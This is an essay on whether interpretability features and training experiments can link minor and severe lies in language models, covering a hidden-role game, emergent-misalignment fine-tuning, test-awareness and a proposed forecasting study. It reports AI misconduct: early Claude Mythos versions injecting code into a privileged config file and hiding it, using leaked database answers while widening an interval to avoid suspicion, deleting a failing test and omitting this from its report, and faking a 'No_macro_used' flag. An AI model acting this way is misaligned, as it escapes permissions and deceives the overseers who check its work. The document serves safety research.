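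This process doesn't require the patterns to mean anything to people, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A person or another language model later reads the passages in which a feature is most active, proposes a label, and tests it by using it to predict where the feature will be active in other text. A label can pass this test by naming something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to, and it may then fail on a different kind of text.

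For example, a feature might be most active in novels and news stories in which someone is deceived. The label "deception" would predict its activity well in similar texts. But the feature may respond to descriptions of deceit and stay inactive when the model itself generates a false statement. The label remains a hypothesis until someone tests the feature on the model's own lies.

### A game with hidden roles

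*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels in a game adapted from the party game Secret Hitler. The model reads an invented transcript of the first five rounds and learns that it is the Fascist Leader and wins if the other players elect it president. Two players ask it whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and a new president can pardon any offence.

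All 38 models lied at least once, but this evidence is limited because some models played only twice and none played more than 30 times. Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 games. The prompt also told the models to play "ruthlessly to win" and to care about nothing else. The lies were strategic but low-stakes, like bluffs in poker, and the rules practically encouraged them.

The researchers then examined Gemma 2 using Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for that model family. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. The last two labels suggest features that respond to text about public falsehoods, so it is not surprising that they were inactive in a board game. A feature labelled as secrecy was reliably active, but the game involves secret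 roles, and the feature might have been just as active for an honest player.

The deception features were also mostly inactive when Gemma read a few of GPT-4's lies from the original insider-trading simulation. But Gemma didn't tell those lies itself, so this is weak evidence about what happens inside a model when it deceives its own manager.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to change the lies by steering. They adjusted more than 100 features in Llama 3.3 70B by hand, many with labels related to deception, while it played a version of the game with snails and slugs instead of political parties. The model continued to claim that it was a snail when it was the slugs' leader, whether they turned the "tactical deception and misdirection methods" feature fully down or fully up. Steering did work on simpler subjects. For example, it could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

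There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features together sometimes prevented the lie but left the model barely coherent. Turning up a feature for linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Turning up the feature labeled "people falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie in response to prompts it otherwise answered honestly.

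### Bad labels or different mechanisms?

Despite these results, lying in the game may still have something in common with other lies. Turning down a feature changes nothing if the feature is inactive. DeLeeuw and colleagues measured the features' activity in Gemma but did most of their steering in Llama, so the Llama features may have been inactive too. Turning up a deception feature can't reveal much either if the model is already lying. Turning one up in a model that is being honest is more informative, and at least one feature did induce lies in that case.

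The dictionary may also lack the relevant feature, or split it across several entries that seem unrelated. As with Pandey's attention heads, a large model might have other ways to produce the same answer when researchers suppress one feature at a time.

But the lies may have no mechanism of their own. The model might work out that claiming to be a snail wins the game, much as it would work out a chess move. In that case, there would be no deception feature for better labels to reveal.

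Researchers could separate these explanations by ignoring the labels and comparing players who say the same thing. "I am a snail" is honest when a snail says it and a lie when a slug does. If some combination of features distinguished the two cases, researchers could test whether it also distinguished lies about capital cities from honest answers. They would have to rule out features that only represent the assigned role.

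DeLeeuw and colleagues did analyse unlabelled features, but in a different setting and with a different comparison. They gave Llama 149 variations on the insider-trading prompt and sorted its responses by whether it carried out the trade, found the trade but held back, or did neither. They then ranked features by:

difference = | average activation when trading − average activation when refusing |

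The two groups formed visible clusters, which the researchers describe as a separation of deceptive from compliant responses. However, the comparison was between trading and refusing to trade, not between lying about a trade and admitting it. The labels of the leading features fit this interpretation: quantity fields in structured data, securities market regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. A model that places an order writes out quantities and commands, and one that refuses does not, so these features could separate the two groups regardless of whether the model would later lie to its manager.

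### Cover-ups by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview

The games and simulations don't show what happens when a model deceives someone during real work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a report on the model's tests and risks, describes two cover-ups by early versions of the model during coding sessions with Anthropic staff. Anthropic says it has not seen such cover-ups in the final version.

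In one session, the model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. It found a way to inject code into a configuration file that ran with higher privileges, and wrote the code to disable itself afterwards. In a comment, the model wrote that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features that Anthropic associates with strategic manipulation were active while the model ran the clean-up commands. A feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active while it wrote the line that triggered the exploit.

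In the other session, instructions barred the model from reading certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. It accidentally ran too broad a search, which returned the answer. The model submitted that number without disclosing how it got it, and widened the confidence interval around it to avoid suspicion. None of the worrying features was active during the accidental search. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation became active when the model chose the interval.

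The comparison in the second case shows that the features did not simply respond to databases or to this particular task. But the model was also writing out its reasoning, including that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". A feature for avoiding suspicion might respond to those words in the same way if the model were reading about someone else's fraud. The features in the first case are harder to explain this way because the comment gave an innocent reason for the clean-up, although the model had earlier called its plan "sneaky".

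Researchers also risk selecting features to fit a story. Many features are active at any moment, and someone who already knows that the model covered something up can pick out those with suitable names. Anthropic reduced this risk in its wider monitoring of the model's training by listing concepts such as deception in advance and finding features for them using pairs of contrasting examples. It then flagged a transcript if one of these features was more active than in about 99% of a reference set. However, a search that uses a feature to find bad behaviour can't show how often bad behaviour occurs without the feature.

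### What the features respond to

Some of Anthropic's other cases show why feature labels should be interpreted carefully. In a training task that involved deleting files, a bug left the model without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered doing so. Emptying the files was a valid solution to the task, and the model had not lied to anyone, so the feature's activity does not indicate how serious the behaviour is.

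In another case, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a risky permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then left a place in the script where the user could add the setting later. Features for secrecy and evasion were active, though the model's text mentioned neither. Yet other readings suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. Features like these could therefore be active in both a cover-up and an innocent workaround.

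Anthropic also tested the effect of changing a feature's activity. In one session, a user asked for a signed code change, but the model lacked the credentials and began to search the computer's memory for them. Reducing a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model use ordinary methods instead. Increasing the feature also made it search less, because it recognised the action as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad behaviour more common, but a large increase made it rarer.

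So even if minor and severe lies shared a feature like this one, we couldn't tell from a strong reading whether to expect more lies or fewer. The feature might represent a forbidden option the model is about to take, or a danger it is about to avoid. Similarly, in Pandey's experiment on Gemma, removing heads shared between sycophancy and true-or-false judgements increased the model's agreement with users who were wrong.

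Training also affected different kinds of misbehaviour differently. Anthropic took transcripts that it had flagged for misconduct, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the base model and the finished model continue them. The finished model cheated on tasks and took excessive initiative more often than the base model, but deceived and concealed slightly less often. This is some evidence against the idea that a single tendency sets all these rates, but the comparison is imperfect because it is hard to say how a base model would naturally behave as a coding assistant. The effects of individual features also often changed during training, so a feature that promotes concealment in an early version of a model may not do so in a later one.

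Anthropic's accounts of these cases don't compare the readings with those from sycophantic answers or other small lies by the same model. They therefore don't show whether the "strategic manipulation" feature is just as active when the model flatters a user, or active only when it has something serious to hide.

### Turning activations into text

Anthropic also used a tool that describes activations in English, so that researchers don't have to interpret a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how it works. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. The *verbaliser* takes a single list of activations and writes a short description. The *reconstructor* reads only that description and tries to recover the original numbers. The researchers train both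 to make the recovered activations as accurate as possible, and measure success by:

share explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean)

If the original activations have an average squared distance of 10 from their mean, and the average squared error is 3, the share explained is 0.7. The finished tools for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can allow accurate reconstruction without being readable, so the researchers first taught the verbaliser to summarise the preceding text, then penalised it for straying too far from that style. The descriptions still often contain invented details. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that they were about 64% accurate on general topics and 24% on specific details such as quotations or numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over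 several words. They could only check claims about the text given to the model, not claims about the model's goals or beliefs.

Šekrst and Geld argue that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description *identifies* an activation, which it can do without saying what the activation contains. For example, "someone hiding a trade from a manager" might help the reconstructor find the right activations simply because the phrase suggests a report about trading. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence of this gap from a closely related tool built by Chalnev. The tool's descriptions picked out the correct activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

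*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes another objection, that a tool like this may just restate nearby text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some copying, but also showed that edited descriptions can change behaviour. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers much more often.

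This shows that the information recovered from the description can affect the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld note that it doesn't show the model held a belief about its reward, because the same steering could also act on an instruction or a tendency towards certain outputs.

### A sum, a macro and a deleted test

One case in the natural language autoencoder work comes close to minor dishonesty. A user gave Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model's instructions told it to report results accurately, but it reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which gave the user a misleading account of what the tool had found.

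The verbaliser's descriptions did not refer to deception until the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model noticing a discrepancy, not planning to deceive. They checked this with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. The graph showed that the model had computed the answer while processing the question. A feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92" when the model replied.

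Descriptions of the Mythos cover-ups also referred to deception and avoiding detection. But they came from a different model with a separately trained verbaliser, so the similar wording doesn't establish that the underlying activations are alike, or that minor and severe dishonesty share a signal. A separate account of the arithmetic misreport attributes it to a remembered answer rather than an intent to mislead. Both models may detect that something is wrong but behave as they do for different reasons.

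In two episodes from Mythos's training, the stakes were low but the dishonesty looked more deliberate. In one, the task forbade macros, but the model used them and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. The verbaliser described this as a trick to fool a checker. But the verbaliser is itself a language model, and it may have guessed this from the variable's name, as a human reader might.

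In the other episode, the model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, then reported that all five tests passed without mentioning the deletion. The descriptions referred to grading at about 10% of the words, and some described worries about a penalty for deleting tests, although the model never mentioned grading in its text. A feature for knowingly breaking rules was also active. Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader and suspects that its sparse autoencoder had failed to learn one. It did not test whether thoughts about the grader caused the behaviour in either episode.

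Under Hale's narrower hypothesis, the deleted test is the kind of near miss worth studying. The model broke a rule and left this out of its report, as the insider trader does. Because the test file and the cover-ups involved versions of the same model, Anthropic could in principle compare the same features across these cases. The comparison would also need honest cases, such as one where the model deletes the file and says so.

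In one experiment, a trivial action did reveal a hidden goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it does so. One supposed flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes. When an auditing agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, the verbaliser sometimes described this as exploiting a known bias in the scoring system. A sparse autoencoder revealed only a feature about chocolate in recipes.

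Adding chocolate isn't a lie, and the researchers had trained the model to connect such habits with its hidden goal. The experiment shows that investigators can trace a minor habit to a serious secret if the secret causes the habit, but it doesn't show that small lies in ordinary models have such a cause. The method was also unreliable. The Decoder reports that agents with the tool but not the training data found the underlying cause in 12% of runs, although agents with other tools almost never did.

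### When the model suspects a test

Minor and severe lies might also appear to share a feature because researchers elicit both in artificial situations. If the model detects that the situations are artificial, researchers could mistake a feature representing "this is a test" for a deception feature.

Suppose such a feature is active in 80% of the dishonest examples and 20% of the honest ones, perhaps because the researchers used elaborate scenarios to provoke lies and ordinary questions to get honest answers. If each lie is paired with each honest answer, the feature would be active only in the lie in 64% of pairs, and active in both or neither in 32%. Counting each of these ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.80. If the datasets of minor and severe lies had the same imbalance, the feature would score 0.80 on both without carrying any information about honesty.

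Models seem to suspect tests without saying so. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In one transcript, it chose not to blackmail him and didn't mention a test in its reasoning, but according to the verbaliser's descriptions, the scenario felt constructed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 words from each response in 16 evaluations and counted a transcript as aware if any description referred to a test. In 10 of the evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this standard, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned its suspicion.

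Mythos Preview showed signs of awareness that it was being tested in 7.6% of its turns in automated tests. In transcripts of Anthropic's own coding work, it did so in 7 of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%. Both cover-ups happened in such work, so suspicion of a test is a less likely explanation for the features there than in the insider-trading simulation. In the macro and deleted-test episodes, awareness may not be a confound at all, because if the model was trying to fool a grader, thinking about the grader was part of the deception.

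Test awareness is hard to measure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their measure fell when they made prompts more realistic and rose when they steered the model towards awareness. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial wording or benchmark format would change in the same ways. In Mythos, results from a separate probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with those from the verbaliser.

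In an early version of Mythos, Anthropic also suppressed three related directions representing being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The model became noticeably more willing to help with misuse, but its deception scores rose only slightly, with no transcript above 4 out of 10. Suspicion of a test therefore seems to have had little effect on how much this model deceived people. Such suspicion could still account for a signal found in both minor and severe lies, because a feature can track suspicion without affecting what the model says. Researchers could check this by measuring the "strategic manipulation" feature when the model suspects a test but answers honestly.

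## Training experiments and the search for a predictive link

Finding the same attention heads or features behind two lies doesn't show what determines how often a model tells each one. Training experiments can get closer to an answer because researchers control one of the causes. They train one copy of a model on fairly mild misbehaviour and a second copy on harmless examples of the same kind, then test both for severe misbehaviour that wasn't in the training data. If only the first copy shows it, the training must have changed something that affects both the mild and the severe behaviour. Comparing that copy's activations before and after training may reveal what changed.

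In the toy model, the question is whether training that makes motives for minor lies more common also makes motives for severe lies more common. Pandey's training experiment reduced sycophancy but did not test this. Most experiments that go further train models on bad advice or insecure code, and most of them test for malice, so they provide only partial evidence about lying.

### From bad car advice to bank robbery

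Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on one narrow kind of bad output can make it malicious in general, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. As Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley's team fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to unrelated questions. Most of the effect disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course. The code had hardly changed, so the model must have learned something from the apparent intent behind it.

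In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for what changes inside the model. For each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 user questions and three sets of answers, which were correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them with 44 prompts that might draw out bad behaviour, counting an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. The copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

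The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to see what fine-tuning had changed. They recorded each feature's activity on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, chose 1,000 features whose activity had risen, and steered the original model with each of them. They kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down suppressed such answers in the misaligned copies.

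The feature's activity also separated every misaligned copy from every aligned one. This is not very surprising, because the researchers had chosen the feature by comparing models before and after this kind of training. Their test with mixed training data is more impressive. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already much more active, although the model scored zero for misalignment. Malicious answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice was wrong or 75% of the code examples were bad. The feature's activity was therefore an early warning of misaligned behaviour, but of a kind the researchers had already used to find the feature.

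The features don't all affect the same behavior. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate about facts, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. Someone who counted only a model's false statements could miss an increase in the toxic persona feature's activity.

### From cheating on tests to deception

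A smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to dishonesty. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples that passed their tests by cheating, for instance by skipping a test or writing the expected answer into the code, and a control copy on examples without cheating. Neither copy gave malicious answers to the 44 prompts. But the cheating copy was more likely than the control to give confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, remove safety checks that got in the way of its task, and invent facts about events after its training data ended. A version of the reasoning model o3-mini that had learned to cheat through trial and error showed the first two changes but not the third.

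The researchers then looked for features that had become more active in the cheating GPT-4o. One responds strongly to conversations in which one character lies to another. Turning it up in the original model increased all three kinds of bad behaviour, and only one other feature increased the false confidence about tools more. The toxic persona feature did not increase this false confidence, although it increased the other two behaviours.

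This is the best evidence from training that a feature for deception might connect a mild fault to more serious ones. It is preliminary, and it would be stronger if turning the feature down in the cheating copy made that copy more honest. The outcomes also aren't clear cases of severe deception, because a model that answers without the tool it needs may be guessing, and one that removes a safety check may do so openly. Researchers could test whether the same cheating copy hides the tip in the trading simulation more often than the control copy does.

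### Does bad training always move a model the same way?

To test how widely these findings hold, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or computer security, and a control on good advice from the same field. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Features for manipulation, sarcasm, roleplay and attempts to bypass safety rules became more active in all four models, while features for refusals and the assistant's identity became less active.

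About 20% of the features the researchers picked for steering could cause misalignment by themselves, and one in Gemma 3 27B raised the misalignment rate to 62%. Random features from the same pool almost never had this effect, so the labels were informative. But how much a feature's activity changed during training did not predict how much it affected behaviour, and some features that could cause misalignment could not remove it. A measure of overlap that counts which features become more active during both minor and severe lies could therefore give most weight to features with little effect on behaviour.

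Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that emergent misalignment follows a common direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's team found this direction by subtracting a misaligned model's average activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. The directions from models trained on different bad datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Wang and colleagues add that steering with such a direction made an ordinary model misaligned, and ablating it made several misaligned models behave better.

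Li and colleagues suspected that the datasets gave similar directions partly because they all consisted of people asking for advice. In Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, they found a cosine of 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Format alone made a difference in a Qwen model, where the directions from medical advice and from the same advice rewritten as computer code had a cosine of only 0.46.

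Ying and colleagues' work on probes showed that low cosines can be misleading, so the ablations matter more. After training on bad medical advice, Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from an insecure-code version of the same starting model raised it to 15.28%. A comparison with random directions would help show whether this increase is specific to insecure code. Even so, the result suggests that a direction found with one kind of bad behaviour may not control another.

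### A structure that exists before the training

If fine-tuning creates the connection between mild and severe behaviour, we shouldn't expect to find it in models without that fine-tuning. Nadaf therefore looked for it before any harmful training. He gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same text twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the text was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt described the speaker. He summarised this difference in a small set of directions, a *persona subspace*, and found that the subspaces for four unrelated fields overlapped far more than random ones would.

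He then intervened on the subspace. The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers.

| Training and intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Bad advice, no intervention | 27.7% |
| Bad advice, persona subspace removed during training | 0.0% |
| Bad advice, random subspace removed during training | 27.5% |
| No harmful training, persona subspace added | up to 45.4% |

The last row shows that the subspace can produce misalignment in a model that has had no harmful training. The second row is harder to interpret, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. This could happen if the subspace is a common cause of bad advice and general malice, but also if the intervention simply stopped the model from learning the bad advice, leaving it nothing to generalise from. Removing the subspace from a model that had already learned to misbehave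 eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment, so other mechanisms may also produce the behaviour once it has been learned.

Nadaf studied one model, and the outcome he examined was broad misalignment, which is different from dishonesty. A model that openly recommends crimes is malicious but not deceptive, and a model can hide a mistake without wishing anyone harm.

### What narrow training does to honesty

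In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured dishonesty itself. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on correct, subtly wrong or severely wrong examples of code, maths and medical advice. They then tested whether it would contradict its own beliefs under pressure, and whether it would reason correctly in writing but give a misleading answer. The second test has separate sections for sycophancy and strategic deception, so it shows whether a minor and a more serious form of dishonesty rise together.

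| Training data | Sycophancy | Strategic deception |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 23.3% |
| Code, correct | 12.5% | 23.7% |
| Code, subtly insecure | 23.3% | 43.2% |
| Code, severely insecure | 34.9% | 34.9% |
| Maths, correct | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Maths, subtly wrong | 20.9% | 31.1% |
| Maths, severely wrong | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Medical advice, correct | 14.0% | 26.7% |
| Medical advice, subtly wrong | 25.6% | 40.0% |
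| Medical advice, severely wrong | 25.6% | 35.6% |

Each of the six badly trained versions has higher rates of both sycophancy and deception than the matching version trained on correct examples. Across the ten versions, the two rates correlate at about 0.74, but this comes entirely from the contrast between good and bad training. Among the six badly trained versions, the correlation is about −0.09, so knowing which was most sycophantic would not have helped predict which was most deceptive. Across ten versions of a small Qwen model, the correlation is only 0.23.

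Six versions are too few to rule out a correlation, and the rates are noisy because each section has fewer than 50 questions. For strategic deception, for example, the rates of 23.7% and 43.2% correspond to about 9 lies in 38 answers and 19 in 44. Some results also went the other way. On one test of spreading disinformation under pressure, the Qwen model's honesty score rose from 44 out of 100 before any fine-tuning to 98 after training on bad medical advice.

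In another experiment, Hu and colleagues came close to training a model on flattery. They had Llama play a therapist for simulated users, some of whom were biased and might reward it for supporting harmful ideas, then fine-tuned it on the conversations that users rated most highly. When the share of biased users rose from none to all, sycophancy rose from 23% to 37% and strategic deception from 29% to 38%. But with a training method that also learned from the lowest-rated conversations, sycophancy rose by only 3 points and strategic deception fell slightly, while sandbagging rose from 39% to 61%. The training clearly affected honesty, but the kind of dishonesty that increased depended on the method.

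Hu and colleagues compared what the models wrote, not their activations, so their results don't show whether the same internal change made the models both more sycophantic and more deceptive. A natural next step would be to apply Wang and colleagues' method to these versions, particularly to see whether the deception feature rises in the ones that lie strategically.

### Would the behaviours move together without the training?

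All these researchers pushed models hard towards bad behaviour, and behaviours that rise together under such pressure may vary separately in ordinary models. Heavy drinking makes both slurred speech and stumbling more common, but among sober people, how clearly someone speaks may be unrelated to how good their balance is.

Some evidence suggests that the pressure has to be unusual. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed answers and code written by people, fewer than 1% of its responses were misaligned as long as it stayed coherent. Vetter and colleagues found web pages that strongly activated the features behind misalignment, many of them stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably make models misaligned, but it did when a language model had first used the same material to write questions and answers for the fine-tuning. Training on content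 that activates a feature therefore does not necessarily change how often the model misbehaves.

Fine-tuning may also produce only the simpler kinds of lie, such as the reflexive denials that Smith and colleagues warned about in model organisms. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct, and proposes comparisons with harmless training to test this. Such damage could connect behaviours that are separate in an intact model.

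The best reply to the objection is that ordinary models already contain the relevant structures. Nadaf found his persona subspace before any harmful training, and Wang and colleagues built their feature dictionary from GPT-4o's activations on its original training text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracked directions for "evil" and "sycophantic" behaviour as a model learned to predict text, and found that they mostly developed early. But these findings show only that the structures exist. The rate of a behaviour can change greatly while the structures remain, as with Meta's update to Llama.

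Researchers could answer the objection more directly by studying the training that ordinary models receive. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) does this for sycophancy, measuring when it emerges and how strongly the data from each training stage activate a sycophancy direction. A similar study could check whether concealment rises at the same stages as sycophancy.

### What researchers have managed to forecast

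Several teams have used internal measurements to predict things other than how often a model will lie. For example, Ying and colleagues' Mahalanobis cosine predicts how well a probe will transfer.

*Persona vectors* help predict how training changes a character trait. Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025. As Li and colleagues describe the method, they compared a model's activations under a prompt that told it to be evil with those under a prompt that told it to be kind. The difference gives a direction *v* for the trait. To estimate how far some fine-tuning has moved the model towards that trait, researchers can calculate:

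shift = (average activations after − average activations before) · *v*

Suppose a model has only two activations, the vector *v* for a trait is (0.6, 0.8), and fine-tuning moves the average activations from (1, 2) to (3, 3). The averages change by (2, 1), so the shift along *v* is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Chen and colleagues used such shifts to help explain why narrow training has broad effects. A developer could use a vector for sycophancy to predict that a dataset will make a model more sycophantic. Using the same vector to forecast concealed trades would require separate evidence that models that shift along it also conceal more.

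Li and colleagues predicted which questions would draw malicious answers after fine-tuning. In the original model, they measured how close each question's activations were to the average for the training data. Closer questions tended to receive more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation was only −0.07 before fine-tuning, so the closer questions weren't simply ones that already drew malicious answers. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method predicts, because the researchers correlated averages over groups of questions and used the layer that worked best. With the advice datasets, the closer questions were also more open-ended, which could account for part of the effect.

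Their finding matters for which minor lies an experiment trains on. If the effects of bad training spread mainly to questions the model represents similarly to the training data, then training a model to give false answers about capital cities may have little effect on how honestly it reports on insider trading. Training it to leave things out of reports on code might have more effect.

Two other studies come closer to predicting lies. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) used 1,500 records of agents at work, half of them honest and half deceptive, to test whether activations before a decision predict if the agent will go on to lie. It also altered these activations to test their effect on the outcome. Such predictions can help a monitor decide which run to stop, but they can't be used to tell which of two models lies more often. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reports that scores for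 deceptive behaviour and deceptive intention rise together in most of the models it tested. Both scores rise as the problems become more complex, so task difficulty could drive both.

No study appears to have measured an internal signal in many models as they told minor lies, then tested whether it predicts how often those models deceive people when the stakes are high. Such a study would test whether common lies can help forecast rare ones.

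### The missing study

The researchers would first collect models that different groups had trained from scratch. They would measure how often each model tells minor lies, using thousands of short questions and some small cases that resemble serious deception, such as a report that doesn't mention that a code test was skipped. Each model must give the correct answer when nothing pushes it towards a false one, so that the researchers don't count mistakes as lies.

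The next step is to give each model an *overlap score*, which measures how far it uses the same internal machinery for minor and severe lies. Researchers could write a fixed set of honest and dishonest examples of both kinds and run all the models on them. They could find the heads or features that matter for the minor lies, ablate them, and measure how much this weakens the model's preference for the severe lie over the honest answer. This score would reflect causal effects, whereas Vetter and colleagues found that the size of a change in activity did not. It also wouldn't require the model to tell severe lies of its own accord. The researchers would have to choose the layers, the ablation method and the formula using a few practice models and then keep them fixed, because otherwise they could try dozens of scores and report the one that happened to fit.

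The outcome would be the rate of severe deception in simulations that can't harm anyone. Shkolnikov's comparison of an informed and an uninformed manager is one way to check that the model conceals a trade to mislead its manager. The researchers would also need to check whether each model suspects a test. A few hundred runs per model aren't enough to measure a rate of 1 in 10,000, so the simulations must provoke deception fairly often in at least some models. With 200 runs and a true rate of 5%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points.

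The simulations also must not provoke deception too easily. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that scores different kinds of misbehaviour separately, reports a deception rate of about 70% for Gemma 4 31B before any harmful fine-tuning. If most models deceive that often, their rates have little room to differ.

Finally, the researchers would compare two forecasts of the severe rate:

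forecast 1 = *a* + *b* × (minor lie rate)

forecast 2 = *a*′ + *b*′ × (minor lie rate) + *c* × (overlap score)

Researchers would fit both forecasts on some developers' models and test them on other developers' models. If forecast 1 beats a guess based on the average severe rate, minor lies help predict severe dishonesty. If forecast 2 then beats forecast 1, looking inside the models improves the prediction. Under Prentice's criteria for surrogate endpoints, a developer would need more evidence before using the minor rate to judge a new training method.

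### How many models it would take

Suppose the researchers first want to know whether the overlap score correlates with the severe rate at all. Ronald Fisher showed that the quantity atanh(*r*), where *r* is the correlation in a sample, has a nearly normal error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) with *n* independent models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of *r* at the 5% significance level, the study needs approximately:

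*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(*r*))² + 3

An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 requires about 29 models, and a correlation of 0.3 requires about 85. Even if Pandey had also measured severe deception, the correlation would have had to be about 0.73 or higher for him to have an 80% chance of detecting it with his twelve models.

Noisy measurements increase the number of models needed. If random error makes up 20% of the variation in the overlap score and 40% of the variation in the rate of severe dishonesty, a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.35 (0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.6)). The study would then need about 63 models instead of 29.

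Fine-tuned versions of the same model are a tempting way to reach such totals, but they add much less information than independently trained ones. In the extreme case, five identical copies of six models give 30 points on a graph and no more information than six. For families of *k* related models, a rough formula for the effective number is:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ₁ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how similar models in the same family are in their overlap scores and their rates of severe dishonesty, respectively. A value of 0 means they are no more alike than models from different families, and 1 means they are identical. With six families of five models and both values at 0.8, the 30 models provide only about as much evidence as eight independent models.

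*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and how much it deteriorated after training on insecure code, but the comparison covered only 13 models, so the estimate is uncertain. By Fisher's method, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.89. The true uncertainty is larger because the models include both DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version, which are not independent. The missing study would also need to control for model size. If larger models tend to have both more overlap and more severe deception, the overlap score might predict deception only because it reflects size.

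Testing whether the overlap score *improves* a forecast requires a separate calculation, because the minor lie rate may already contain most of the same information. Suppose the overlap score and the minor rate each correlate with the severe rate at 0.5, and with each other at 0.7. The correlation that remains between the overlap score and the severe rate after accounting for the minor rate is:

(0.5 − 0.5 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.5²) × (1 − 0.7²)) ≈ 0.24

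Detecting this takes about 132 independent models, although 29 would be enough to detect the overlap score's correlation of 0.5 by itself. Very few organisations train highly capable models from scratch, so a study of that size would have to rely mostly on small models, which are cheap to train but may be too weak to plan and maintain the kind of deception the study is meant to forecast.
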